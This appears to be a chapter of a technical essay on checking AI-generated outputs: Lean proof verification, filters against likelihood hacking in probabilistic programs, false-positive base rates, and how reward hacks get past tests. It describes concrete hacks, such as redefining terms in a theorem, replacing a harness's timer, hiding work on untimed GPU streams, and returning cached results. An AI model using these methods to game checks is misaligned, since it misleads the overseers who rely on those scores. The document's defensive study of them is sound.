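### Banned words and kernel rechecking

Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and then accepts the theorem with a warning. A filter has to reject such proofs, and the simplest way is a text search. *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) describes a test of AI models on 297 formalised conjectures. The benchmark compiled each submission with warnings treated as errors, rejected any that contained one of 19 banned words, and listed the axioms the proof relied on.

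The axiom listing is a much better check than the word list. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and any gap in a proof, or in a theorem the proof relies on, appears in the listing as an extra axiom. A text search of the submitted file misses gaps in imported files.

Other Lean users soon told Hatfield that these checks were not enough. A submission can contain code that runs during compilation and changes Lean's record of which theorems have been proved. It can also change what the statement means. Suppose the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, which is an open problem. If a submission redefines "prime" to mean "odd", the text of the theorem stays the same, but the proof becomes trivial and needs no banned words or extra axioms.

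A bug in Lean itself can have a similar effect. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in versions before 4.20.0 that let a tactic report success without producing a theorem the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean had filled the gap internally, so a search for "sorry" in the text would have found nothing.

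The remedy is to run the finished proof terms through the kernel again. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for submissions that might be malicious, and it counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs among them. The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it examines | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Word ban | The source text | Forbidden steps appearing under their usual names |
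| Axiom listing | The axioms behind a theorem | An honest record of what Lean has proved, and unchanged definitions |
| lean4checker | Stored proofs, replayed through the kernel | Well-formed files and unchanged definitions |
| SafeVerify | Replayed proofs, compared with a trusted file | Safe compilation of the submission |
| Comparator | Exported proofs, compared with a trusted file | A secure sandbox |

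*SafeVerify* takes two compiled files, a target that states the theorem and a submission meant to prove it. It replays both through the kernel, confirms that the statements and definitions match, and allows only the three standard axioms. PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems, has used it to verify some entries on its leaderboard.

Text searches are still useful alongside *SafeVerify* because Lean has keywords that replace a function with different code when the program runs, and these are hard to detect in a compiled file. The tool's documentation suggests banning them in the source text where they matter, for instance when the output is a working program rather than just a theorem. The user is also responsible for compiling the submission safely.

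### How Comparator judges a proof

*Comparator*, a tool from Lean's developers, handles the compilation too. Whoever sets the task writes a trusted *challenge* file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The generator supplies a *solution* file. *Comparator* then does the following:

1. It compiles the challenge in a *sandbox*, which restricts the files that the process can change.
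2. It exports the result to a plain format. Lean's own compiled files load straight into memory, so a malformed one could attack the program that reads it.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It confirms that the solution proves the same theorem as the challenge, and that every definition used in the statement is identical in both. This step would catch the redefinition of "prime".
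5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
6. It replays the whole solution through the kernel.

*Comparator*'s documented steps suggest that it addresses bugs like the one behind the DeepSeek proofs, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues think it doesn't. A theorem that never passed the kernel would be missing from the export or fail the replay.

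Several benchmarks now depend on this tool. *Lean Eval* counts a problem as solved only if *Comparator* accepts the solution. *FormalQualBench*, a set of theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, tells users to check every proof with it. Anthropic used such a comparison to confirm that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

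*Comparator* offers a weaker guarantee if the challenge leaves a definition for the generator to fill in. Suppose the challenge is to replace the blank in "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ___" with "true" or "false" and prove the result. The generator can instead fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof immediate. All the automatic checks pass, so according to the documentation, someone or something else must also review the definition.

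### What the verdict still depends on

*Comparator*'s documentation lists the assumptions behind its verdict. The kernel must be correct and the sandbox must work, which also means trusting the operating system and the hardware. Users must not have compiled the solution earlier outside the sandbox, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file.

Lean can settle a question such as "is this large number prime?" by compiling a program, running it and accepting the answer. This is much faster than having the kernel work through the calculation, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base.

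In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reports that the compiled code of a Lean function for extracting substrings disagreed with the function's logical definition. When the requested substring starts far beyond the end of the string, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Together, the two results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The company used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor displayed its usual signs of success.

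The flaw affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, but it wasn't in the kernel. The axiom listing for the fake proof contained the three standard axioms and a fourth, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Anyone who permitted only the standard three would have rejected the proof.

The fourth axiom, for compiled evaluation, appears under different names. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it "Lean.ofReduceBool", the Lean Language Reference calls it "Lean.trustCompiler", and in the fake proof it had a name built from the name of the theorem. A filter that searched for either documented name would have missed it in the fake proof. Checking against a list of permitted axioms avoids this problem because the filter then rejects any name that isn't on the list.

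Flaws in the kernel are harder to guard against, since no listing reveals them. Lean's developers rely partly on independent versions of the kernel written by different programmers. Lean (2026) lists the original in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself, and explains that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. *Comparator* can run one of the Rust kernels, nanoda, alongside the original, so that a false proof must pass both.

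The Lean Kernel Arena tests these kernels on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed, so soundness comes before completeness. Using independent kernels doesn't protect against a contradiction in the logic itself, because they all implement the same logic.

When the output is a program that someone will run, the trusted base also includes whatever the program runs on. A researcher fuzzed a compression program written in Lean that came with a proof that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte gives back the original. The fuzzer found two bugs. According to a comment in the discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), neither was in the proved code. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which no theorem had ruled out. The theorem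 covers only data that the program itself has compressed, not files that someone else has crafted. The other bug was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that every compiled Lean program uses.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Hatfield first reported only one success, a proof of "Green's Problem 24" that a Gemini model found in 178 seconds. Another Lean user pointed out that the statement was a simple bound already in the literature that someone had mistakenly labelled an open problem. Although the proof was valid, Hatfield withdrew the claim.

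The same gap appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers, 290 of them with Lean code. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count by the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, of around 38 papers whose code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw that Lean accepted the code could easily have assumed it did.

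Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Many of the faults come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Every operation has to return a value, so dividing by zero gives 0, as does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. The rule "a − b + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, because 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. An author who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but is false, or that is true for an irrelevant reason.

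Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which these are the main kinds:

| Kind of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Division that might be by zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that might stop at zero | 796 |
| Functions such as square roots, possibly outside their usual domain | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers that might round | 538 |
| Assumed axioms | 199 |
| Statements with a concrete counterexample | 79 |

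Most of these findings are warnings rather than confirmed faults. For example, the checkers report a division whenever they can't prove automatically that the divisor isn't zero. Only 398 findings come with a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong, and 199 of those are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. The audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks and counted the same problem again in each version, so 4,833 out of about 10,000 problems is not an error rate.

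Faulty formal statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Researchers tested two AI provers on 20 problems with certified faults that made them impossible to prove, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is weaker than intended can raise the score by making the problem easier. An AI system called Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems because the formal version was easier than the question Erdős had asked, which nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

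*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) names specification, regress and utility as the three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. The evidence supports the objection about specification, at least where nobody has reviewed the statement. Regress, the problem that a proof checker needs checking too, is a weaker objection in practice, because a false proof has to exploit the same mistake in every kernel that checks it. The objection about utility concerns proofs that nobody understands. That lack of understanding matters for mathematics as a human activity, but a filter can establish that a theorem is true without explaining why.

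The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 avoids the first two problems about as well as any proof can. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers have accepted it, and that the statement it proves was already in Mathlib, where people had reviewed it before the proof existed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and nobody can yet explain why the argument works.

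New problems have no such reviewed statement, so benchmark designers look for faults in other ways. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) ran automatic attempts to prove or refute its 200 formal statements, since a quick success either way would suggest a mistake. None succeeded. It also confirmed that the formal versions of 50 problems with known answers were provable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to compare formal statements with the original problems. On 92 problems chosen because they had reliable labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

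## False positives: the good outputs each check rejects

In formal statements, 76% of the errors that GPT-5.2 reported were false positives. False positives have three main causes. A rule may ban a construct that has legitimate uses, a checker may flag text that is irrelevant to the property, or a numerical test may use a tolerance or an input that makes a correct output fail.

### Honest programs that use a banned construct

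SafePyMC rejects every program that contains a Potential. Suppose a program draws a coin's bias p uniformly between 0 and 1, adds log(2p) to the score and then observes the flips. The extra term multiplies each run's weight by 2p, which averages 1 over the prior, so M = 1. The term only encodes a prior that favours heads. SafePyMC accepts an equivalent program that draws p from a Beta(2,1) distribution instead.

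Other honest uses are harder to replace. In a medical study that lasts one year, researchers know when some patients died, but they know only that the others survived the year. Suppose survival times follow an exponential distribution with a rate of one per year. A patient who dies at time t contributes the density e^(−t), and a survivor contributes e^(−1), the probability of surviving that long. Over all possible outcomes for one patient,

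M = ∫₀¹ e^(−t) dt + e^(−1) = (1 − e^(−1)) + e^(−1) = 1.

Stan modellers usually add the survivors' term with "target +=", so SafeStan rejects this normalised model.

The single-use restriction also rejects some good programs, such as the double observation at σ ≈ 0.282. Karwowski and colleagues add that double observations can arise naturally in nested inference, where one model contains another inference problem. They defend the restrictions for training, where any exception could be exploited, but consider them needlessly strict for trusted modellers.

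### How many existing Stan models fit SafeStan

To measure how much honest modelling SafeStan excludes, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 distinct Stan models from public sources, including Stan's example collection, conference talks and a textbook. They asked a language model to translate each into SafeStan and label the result.

| Label | Change needed | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
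| As is | None | 315 | 27% |
| Minor | Mechanical, such as reordering statements | 406 | 35% |
| Major | Anything more | 442 | 38% |

The researchers count the first two groups as compatible, which gives 62%. That figure is more useful for a generator, because it can learn to put its statements in the required order. SafeStan would reject 73% of these models if it screened existing code as written.

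The compatibility rate also depends on where the models come from. Of the 302 models from the statistician Michael Betancourt's case studies, 88% were compatible. Without them, the rate for the collection falls to 53%.

The next table shows what blocks the other 442 models. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the published categories.

| What blocks the model | Models |
|---|---|
| Improper priors | 164 |
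| Likelihoods that need their own built-in component | 109 |
| Data that the program would have to rearrange | 50 |
| Custom priors or random processes | 43 |
| Mixtures written by hand | 40 |
| No published category | 36 |

Mixtures are the easiest to fix. Stan has no general built-in mixture, so modellers write one with "target +=", even when the mixture's weights add up to one. The theoretical safe language includes a mixture construct, and SafeStan could add one too. The researchers project that if it did, and modellers replaced improper priors with proper ones, another 204 models would fit, for a total of 925 (79.5%).

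The 109 special likelihoods are harder to support. They include likelihoods for censored data, as in the survival study, and for hidden Markov models, which add up the probabilities of many sequences of unseen states. SafeStan would need a trusted component for each kind, and a mistake in any component could let unnormalised programs through.

Rejecting improper priors, however, is correct when the reward is the marginal likelihood, because a generator could otherwise raise its reward without limit by choosing ever smaller units. Suppose a program models y as Gaussian with mean β and standard deviation 1, and treats all values of β as equally likely. Replacing the mean with β/1000, as if β were in millimetres instead of metres, leaves the program's predictions unchanged but makes the integral over β 1,000 times larger, so log Z(y) rises by 6.9 nats.

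This factor cancels when a modeller only wants to estimate β from the data. It also cancels in the Stan regression experiment, where the reward was a difference between two values of log Z, so an improper prior does no harm there as long as the training data give a finite Z. Rejecting a program for its improper prior can therefore be a false positive under this reward, even if it would be correct under another.

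Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing improper priors with very wide proper ones. This restores M = 1, but the width then affects the score. Widening a normal prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 lowers log Z by about 4.6 nats if the data favour values of β near the prior's centre. A generator would learn to avoid the wide priors that cautious modellers often prefer.

The 62% figure also depends on the language model's labels. For models labelled "as is" or "minor", the researchers ran both the original and the translation and confirmed that the results matched. This is good evidence, though some runs may have used small synthetic datasets, and two different programs can agree on one dataset. The researchers describe no similar check for models labelled "major", for which the language model returned no translation. A better translator might have found mechanical rewrites for some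 of those models, so 62% may be too low.

It may also be too high, because the instructions let the translator add a copy of the data under a new name. Their example of a minor change copies y in a program that averages y before observing it. SafeStan protects y but not the copy. During training, a generator with access to such a copy could centre a very narrow Gaussian on it and give every data point an enormous density. A trainer therefore has to forbid copies, and any model that needs one would no longer fit.

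### An audit of rejected programs

Another way to look for false positives is to examine a rule's rejections with a different kind of check. Karwowski and colleagues did this for SafePyMC with a numerical audit of 108 rejected high-reward programs, all from the two large coin-flip runs. They confirmed likelihood hacking in 86 and left the other 22 unresolved.

A single sequence with a likelihood reliably above 1 confirms a hack. "Unresolved" means that the calculations did not establish whether M equals 1.

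The 22 programs remain suspicious because a normalised program can't have a positive log-likelihood on coin flips. Either their M is above 1 or their rewards were estimation errors. An error is plausible for a reward just above zero, since noise could push a normalised program's reward that high if it gives the observed flips a probability close to one. SafePyMC was therefore right about at least 80% of the 108 programs, and possibly all of them.

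But the audit left out the programs most likely to be false positives. In the same two runs, 1,410 valid programs contained a Potential, and at least 1,300 of these had rewards of zero or below. SafePyMC would reject them all. A harmless term like log(2p) would normally appear in this group, because it can't raise the true log-likelihood above zero.

### Matching text without its context

A text search flags a Potential mentioned only in a comment as if the program used it, which probably explains five of the eight penalties in the SafeStan training run. A checker could avoid this mistake by ignoring comments. False positives are harder to avoid when the same text is a violation only in some contexts.

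*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small coding agent to repair software and searched its runs for signs of cheating. One rule flags commands that read a repository's history. An agent may read an old version to find out when a bug first appeared, which is ordinary debugging, but it may also find a later version that contains the official fix. The two commands can look alike, but they differ in whether the version is older or newer than the one the agent started from.

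Another rule flags downloads from code-hosting sites. It catches an agent that fetches the official fix, but also one that fetches an example linked in the bug report. The rules also flag edits to test files, although good programmers often add a test for the bug they have just fixed.

Static analysers examine more than text, but they can make a similar mistake when the relevant code is elsewhere. A function may use a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that it is valid, because the code that calls the function has already checked. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies such cases as a routine source of false positives. The paper's tool, LeanGuard, tries to prove that a guard protects each dangerous operation. If it can't, it treats the missing proof as one piece of evidence about the function, not as a defect in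 itself, because the guard may be outside the code it examined.

### Tolerances that honest programs exceed

In the kernel experiments, 107 rejections of correct kernels came from inputs so extreme that ordinary rounding errors exceeded the tolerance. The eight-sequence test for M can also reject a legitimate program if noise pushes the program's estimate of log M outside the tolerance of 0.05.

The test wrongly flags the honest uniform coin program about 4% of the time if the error in each estimate of log Z(y) has a standard deviation of 0.06, and about 22% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.1. A looser tolerance would reduce these false positives but let larger score bonuses through. Using more particles reduces the noise without this drawback but takes more computing time.

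The test seems to cause few false positives on coin programs. Karwowski and colleagues applied it to 638 programs from runs with a filter, and it flagged none. If nearly all of those programs were honest, the false positive rate is probably below 0.5%. Estimates could be noisier for more complicated models.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate check can raise mostly false alarms if bad outputs are rare. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 outputs, of which 3% are bad, and a check catches every bad one but also flags 10% of the good ones. The check flags 30 bad outputs and 97 good ones (10% of 970), so only 24% of its 127 flags are right.

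More generally, let b be the share of outputs that are bad, c the share of bad outputs that the check catches, and f the share of good outputs that it flags. Then

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

The table applies this formula to a check that catches every bad output.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Flags that are right if f = 10% | Flags that are right if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
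| 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 3% | 24% | 76% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 23% |

If training makes bad outputs rarer, a lower row of the table applies, and a larger share of the check's flags are false positives even though the check hasn't changed.

The rules that Kim and colleagues used flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and language-model judges confirmed cheating in only 31 of those, or 5.7%. If those 31 were the only runs with cheating, the rules wrongly flagged 21% of the rest. The judges examined only flagged runs, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

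The count of 31 is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives rates of 2.5% and 3.07% for attempted cheating, which would be about 62 or 77 of the 2,499 runs. Even with 77 real cases, only 14% of the flags would be correct.

The researchers deliberately made the rules over-inclusive because the judges would review every flag. This worked reasonably well, since the judges did not have to review 78% of the runs. The rules would make a very poor automatic penalty, because they would punish about 17 honest runs for each confirmed case of cheating.

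### Flagged code with no working exploit

Security researchers can test whether a flag is correct by attacking the flagged code. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to hide known kinds of weakness in changes to real web applications. For 600 of these changes, they compared a static analyser's output with the result of running an exploit against the application.

| | Exploit works | Exploit fails |
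|---|---|---|
| Analyser flags the change | 390 | 35 |
| Analyser doesn't flag it | 19 | 156 |

The analyser flagged 18% of the changes that the exploit couldn't break (35 of 191) and missed 5% of those it could (19 of 409). Of its 425 flags, 92% were on changes the exploit could break. That share is high partly because the exploit could break 68% of the changes in the sample. If it could break only 5%, about one flag in five would be correct at the same error rates.

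Pahwa and colleagues give a similar warning about their AI reviewer, which catches 84% of the vulnerable changes to one application and flags 10% of the clean ones. If 5% of changes were vulnerable, 31% of its flags would be correct. That share would fall to 8% if 1% of changes were vulnerable.

Some of the 35 flagged changes without a working exploit may still be vulnerable, so 18% is probably an overestimate of the analyser's false positive rate. Each exploit tests for only one kind of weakness, using a single request to the running application. An attacker might succeed with a different request, and the researchers acknowledge that their exploits don't cover weaknesses that take several steps or depend on the application's state. The 19 misses, by contrast, are real, because a successful exploit shows that an attack works.

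Even so, requiring a working exploit makes sense in this training set-up, because the attacking model earns a reward for hiding a weakness. If a warning from the static analyser were enough to prove a weakness, the model could earn rewards for harmless code that only looked vulnerable.

### What a false positive costs

When people or other software will use the output, a false positive wastes the work that went into it and the time someone spends on the false alarm. An AI generator can often replace a rejected output with little extra work. If a filter rejected 38% of good outputs at random, the generator would need about 1.6 good attempts for each one accepted. But real rejections aren't random. If a task calls for a survival model with censored data and the filter rejects every such model, more attempts won't help.

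False positives lower benchmark scores and can change how models rank. Suppose two AI models each solve 90% of the tasks, but the check wrongly rejects a fifth of one model's correct solutions because of the method they use to add numbers. That model scores 72% and the other scores 90%.

The effect of a checker's errors on training depends on whether they are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a checker by the share of correct responses it rejects, which it calls false negatives, and the share of incorrect ones it accepts. It also lists verifiers that can make these errors, from exact-answer checkers to language-model judges. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 17% of incorrect ones, both at random, and gives a reward of 1 for each output it accepts. Correct outputs then receive an average reward of 0.9, and incorrect ones receive 0.17. Training still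 favours correct outputs, but the gap in average reward shrinks from 1 to 0.73.

Systematic errors are worse. Suppose a generator solves a task by one legitimate method 80% of the time and by another 20% of the time, and the filter always rejects the second. If accepted outputs earn 1 and rejected outputs earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. A training method that compares each reward with the group's average gives the first method +0.2 and the second −0.8, so the generator learns to abandon the second. The false positives then disappear from the training data, and the falling rejection rate looks like an improvement in the generator. This follows from how the rewards are calculated, but the SafeStan run, with 12 steps and eight penalties, was too small to show whether it happens in practice.

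Correct rejections are especially important to some training methods. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses tasks where failing a check is reliable evidence of a bad output, but passing is only weak evidence of a good one. A failure is reliable evidence if every correct solution must pass the check, as with a required output format. A ban on "target +=" doesn't meet this condition as a test of good statistics, because an honest survival model fails it. The paper also warns that a language model used as a checker may reject valid solutions.

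The filter's verdicts alone don't show which rejections were wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related limit, that in general a trainer can't use what it observes to guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. They propose separately auditing some outputs for correctness. To find a method the generator has already abandoned, a trainer also needs good examples from elsewhere, such as the published Stan models.

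## How bad outputs get past each kind of check

Loosening a filter so that it rejects fewer good outputs usually lets more bad ones through. These false negatives come from a few gaps, each with its own fix.

| Kind of check | Gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic rule | The rule matches words, and the language has other ways to do the same thing | List the permitted constructs instead of the banned ones |
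| Syntactic rule | The program changes or loads code after the inspection | Inspect the final compiled form |
| Syntactic rule | The rule covers a translation, and some outputs don't translate | Reject whatever the checker can't analyse |
| Semantic check | The tests leave out some inputs | Choose inputs that target likely faults |
| Semantic check | The error is smaller than the tolerance | Set the tolerance separately for each task |
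| Semantic check | The output can reach the test harness or the timer | Isolate the harness from the output |
| Semantic check | The specification is weaker than the intent | Review the specification |

### Rules that match words

The banned-word lists for Lean proofs missed forbidden steps that went by other names. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark in which AI models try to make real software run faster, had the same problem in Python. A model can cheat by writing code that checks which function called it to detect whether it is running inside the speed test, and then takes a shortcut only during the test.

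Python programs can refer to the same function in many ways, so searching for the usual names of the functions that reveal the caller would miss some cases. The benchmark therefore parses each edited file into a syntax tree. It works out which function each call refers to, even if the program has renamed it or imported it while running, and checks it against a list of banned functions. The scan ignores calls that predate the model's edits, presumably to avoid attributing the original developers' code to the model.

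This rule is much better than a text search, but it still lists what a program must not do, so it misses any method nobody thought to list. A list of permitted constructs, like the list of permitted axioms for Lean proofs, is safer. SafeStan's restriction to built-in distributions works the same way, but it produces more false positives.

### Code that the inspection doesn't cover

SafePyMC can't be sound because Python code can alter the model's functions after the inspection. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report a related problem that occurred in practice. Their benchmark, from the chipmaker Nvidia, consists of 235 kernel-writing tasks taken from 124 AI models. Some submissions stored ready-made machine code as a text string and loaded it when they ran. A reviewer of the source code would have found an unreadable string in place of the calculation.

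A filter can close this gap by inspecting the machine code that will run, as in Anthropic's proofs about software libraries. It can also reject any program that loads code from outside the inspected text, which takes much less work but excludes programs that need to load such code for a good reason.

The SafeStan training run had a different gap, because programs that failed to translate from PyMC into Stan kept their rewards. Rejecting these programs would have closed the gap but penalised legitimate programs that use features Stan lacks. Karwowski and colleagues avoided this choice in their regression experiment by having the model write Stan directly. The checker and the inference engine then read the same program, so a score term can't disappear in translation.

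### Untested inputs and hidden errors

GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel passed KernelBench because the tests never included a negative number. Choosing test inputs deliberately solves that problem, and varying the dimensions catches kernels that work at only one size. Most tasks in SOL-ExecBench come in about 16 sizes, which vary, for instance, in the number of sequences processed at once (1 to 64) and the sequence length (128 to 8,192 elements). The sizes are public, so a generator could still write a kernel that works only at those sizes. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the task specifies.

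An error can also fit inside the tolerance, as the all-zero softmax output did. For most of their tasks, Lin and colleagues set the tolerance by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, finding the smallest tolerance it needed, and adding a 25% margin. This method gives small outputs a small tolerance, but it relies on an accurate reference, which two KernelBench tasks lacked. Lin and colleagues also reject all-zero outputs unless the correct answer is trivial.

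### Outputs that reach the harness or the timer

Lin and colleagues had AI agents write fast kernels for all 235 tasks, and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. They used run-time checks and a language model that read the source code of every submission before it ran. The table gives the breakdown. Its last row is the remainder after subtracting the published counts, assuming each submission is counted only once.

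| Broad type | What the submission did | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment manipulation | Calculated in lower precision than the task called for | 259 | 6.4% |
| Environment manipulation | Replaced functions that the harness uses, such as the timer | 134 | 3.3% |
| Concurrency | Did work where the timer didn't measure it | 100 | 2.5% |
| State caching | Returned a stored result | 67 | 1.6% |
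| Other | Less common forms of concurrency and caching | 29 | 0.7% |

To catch submissions that replace the timer, the harness now compares the memory addresses of its critical functions before and after each run.

The concurrency exploits work because a GPU can process several queues of operations, called streams, at the same time. If the timer covers only one stream, work in another isn't counted. Lin and colleagues therefore forbid extra streams. They acknowledge that this can prevent legitimate kernels from matching the benchmark's own baseline, but think the loss is small for most of the kernels they care about.

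The benchmark's harness checked a program's output on some runs and measured its speed on others, so a program could compute correct results on the first runs and then quickly return stored results on the timed runs, where the output wasn't checked. The harness now supplies fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses for every timed run, so a program can't use the address to look up an old answer. Checking the output of some randomly chosen timed runs would be a more direct remedy.

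The 14.5% figure includes violations that vary widely in seriousness. Submissions in the largest group typically calculated in 16 bits and converted the result to 32 bits. The benchmark permits lower precision if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance, so these submissions broke a rule about accuracy but didn't tamper with anything. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 8% of submissions. The figure also omits any exploit that both the run-time checks and the language model missed. Because it combines the results of both methods, it doesn't show how well either works alone.

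Isolation can make an exploit harmless even if nobody detects it. Kim and colleagues report that none of their coding agent's attempts to cheat succeeded, in many cases because the harness prevented them. If an agent can't change the tests that determine its score, the filter doesn't need to work out why it edited a test file. The evidence that isolation worked is incomplete, though, because the count would omit any successful hack that the rules and judges missed.

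### Specifications weaker than the intent

An output can pass an accurate, well-isolated test and still be bad if the test checks too little. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system for building training tasks for AI agents that operate computers. One AI model sets up each task, and another writes the program that rewards the agent for completing it. In an early version, the second model could read the first one's set-up files, and some of the reward programs it wrote tested almost nothing. One gave 0.3 points if a spreadsheet existed in the right folder, so an agent could earn the points with an empty file. Another marked a chart as verified without checking it, then gave 0.5 points for the verification.

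The developers stopped the second model from reading the set-up files. They also added a scan that rejects reward programs containing patterns like these and reports the pattern so that the model can try again. The scan is a syntactic rule that protects a semantic check. Like other lists of banned patterns, it can miss a reward program that tests just as little in a form the list doesn't cover.

Another way to review a specification is to run an agent on it and see whether the agent exploits any loopholes. Before releasing SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues ran their kernel-writing agent on every candidate task. They removed the tasks on which the agent gained speed by exploiting an ambiguity in the definition. This method finds loopholes that a human reader might overlook, but only those the agent uses.

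The gap between specification and intent can be large even when experienced developers wrote the tests. Huang and colleagues took their unit tests from real AI software. On average, the five AI models they evaluated wrote kernels that passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks. Only 48% of the kernels that passed left the AI system's accuracy intact when installed in the full software. For tasks that involved fixing or extending an existing kernel, the figure was 20%, though the benchmark has only seven such tasks. Some kernels may have failed because of untested inputs or small numerical errors, not because the tests specified the wrong behavior. Testing the whole system helps in each case.

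### TRACE's syntactic and semantic hacks

Programs can't easily test whether an output matches the intent behind a task, so designers often give this job to a language model. Lin and colleagues, for example, rely on one to find exploits too complicated or well hidden for their run-time checks. Deshpande and colleagues used a benchmark called TRACE to measure how well language models do this job. It contains records of 517 coding sessions, 268 with reward hacking and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them.

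The researchers divide the hacks into two groups. *Syntactic* hacks exploit the mechanics of the evaluation, for example by editing the tests or storing the expected answers. *Semantic* hacks defeat the purpose of a requirement while appearing to meet it, for example by padding code with comments to make it look well documented.

The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection score of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score is an average that counts both missed hacks and false alarms, so it is not the share of hacks found. Comparing the syntactic and semantic categories requires a different measure, how well a model identified the type of hack it had detected. These scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for the syntactic categories and from 0 to 0.4 for the semantic ones.

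TRACE classifies hacks, not checks, so these results don't show that syntactic checks work better than semantic ones. A check of one type can often catch a hack of the other. TRACE counts a program that stores the expected answers as a syntactic hack, but the easiest way to expose it is to run it on new inputs, which is a semantic check. Padding with comments counts as a semantic hack, though a syntactic rule could find much of it by counting lines.

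The results suggest that a language model is a weak reviewer in the cases where designers most need one. The models often cleared a session because the user had accepted the work, or because the agent had disclosed that it took a shortcut. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The sessions are also synthetic, and hacks in real training runs may be easier or harder to recognise.

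### Bad outputs that satisfy the property

Even if every gap in the first table were closed, all checks would still share one, because a check guarantees only its stated property. A normalised model, for example, can still be useless. Accepting such a model does little harm, because the reward already penalises it and the filter only has to stop programs with inflated scores. In the Stan regression experiment, the noise in the data had a standard deviation of 2.3, so the true model would average about −2.3 nats per data point. A model that ignores the predictor and always gives y a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1,000 could never average above −7.8.

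The harmful cases are outputs that satisfy the property being checked but still earn an undeserved score. A kernel that computes the right answer but falsifies its running time passes every correctness test. A normalised statistical program could interfere with the software that calculates its reward. Proving that every program in a language is normalised (M = 1) doesn't rule this out, because the proof assumes that the reward software works as intended.

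Karwowski and colleagues use the term *evaluator-hacking* for gaming the reward while leaving the program's density proper. In a separate 12-step training run on coin flips, they had GPT-5.2 judge 9,203 programs. It labelled five as likelihood hacking, none as evaluator-hacking and the rest as honest. The trainer penalised only the three that GPT-5.2 flagged with at least 80% confidence, so the other two kept their rewards.

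GPT-5.2 found no evaluator-hacking, which is mildly reassuring, but we don't know how many such programs it would have recognised. The eight-sequence test provides a partial check on its other verdicts. It found no unnormalised programs among 420 from runs with this judge, so a rate above about 0.7% is unlikely. At that rate, a run of 9,203 programs would contain about 64 likelihood hacks, so the judge could still have missed far more than it found. The test can't detect evaluator-hacking, because it measures only M.

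### Evasion and selection

A bad output can get past a check through *evasion*, where the generator predicts the check and writes the output to pass it. It can also get past through *selection*, where the generator produces varied outputs and training keeps those that pass and score well. Selection can happen even when the generator has no information about the check.

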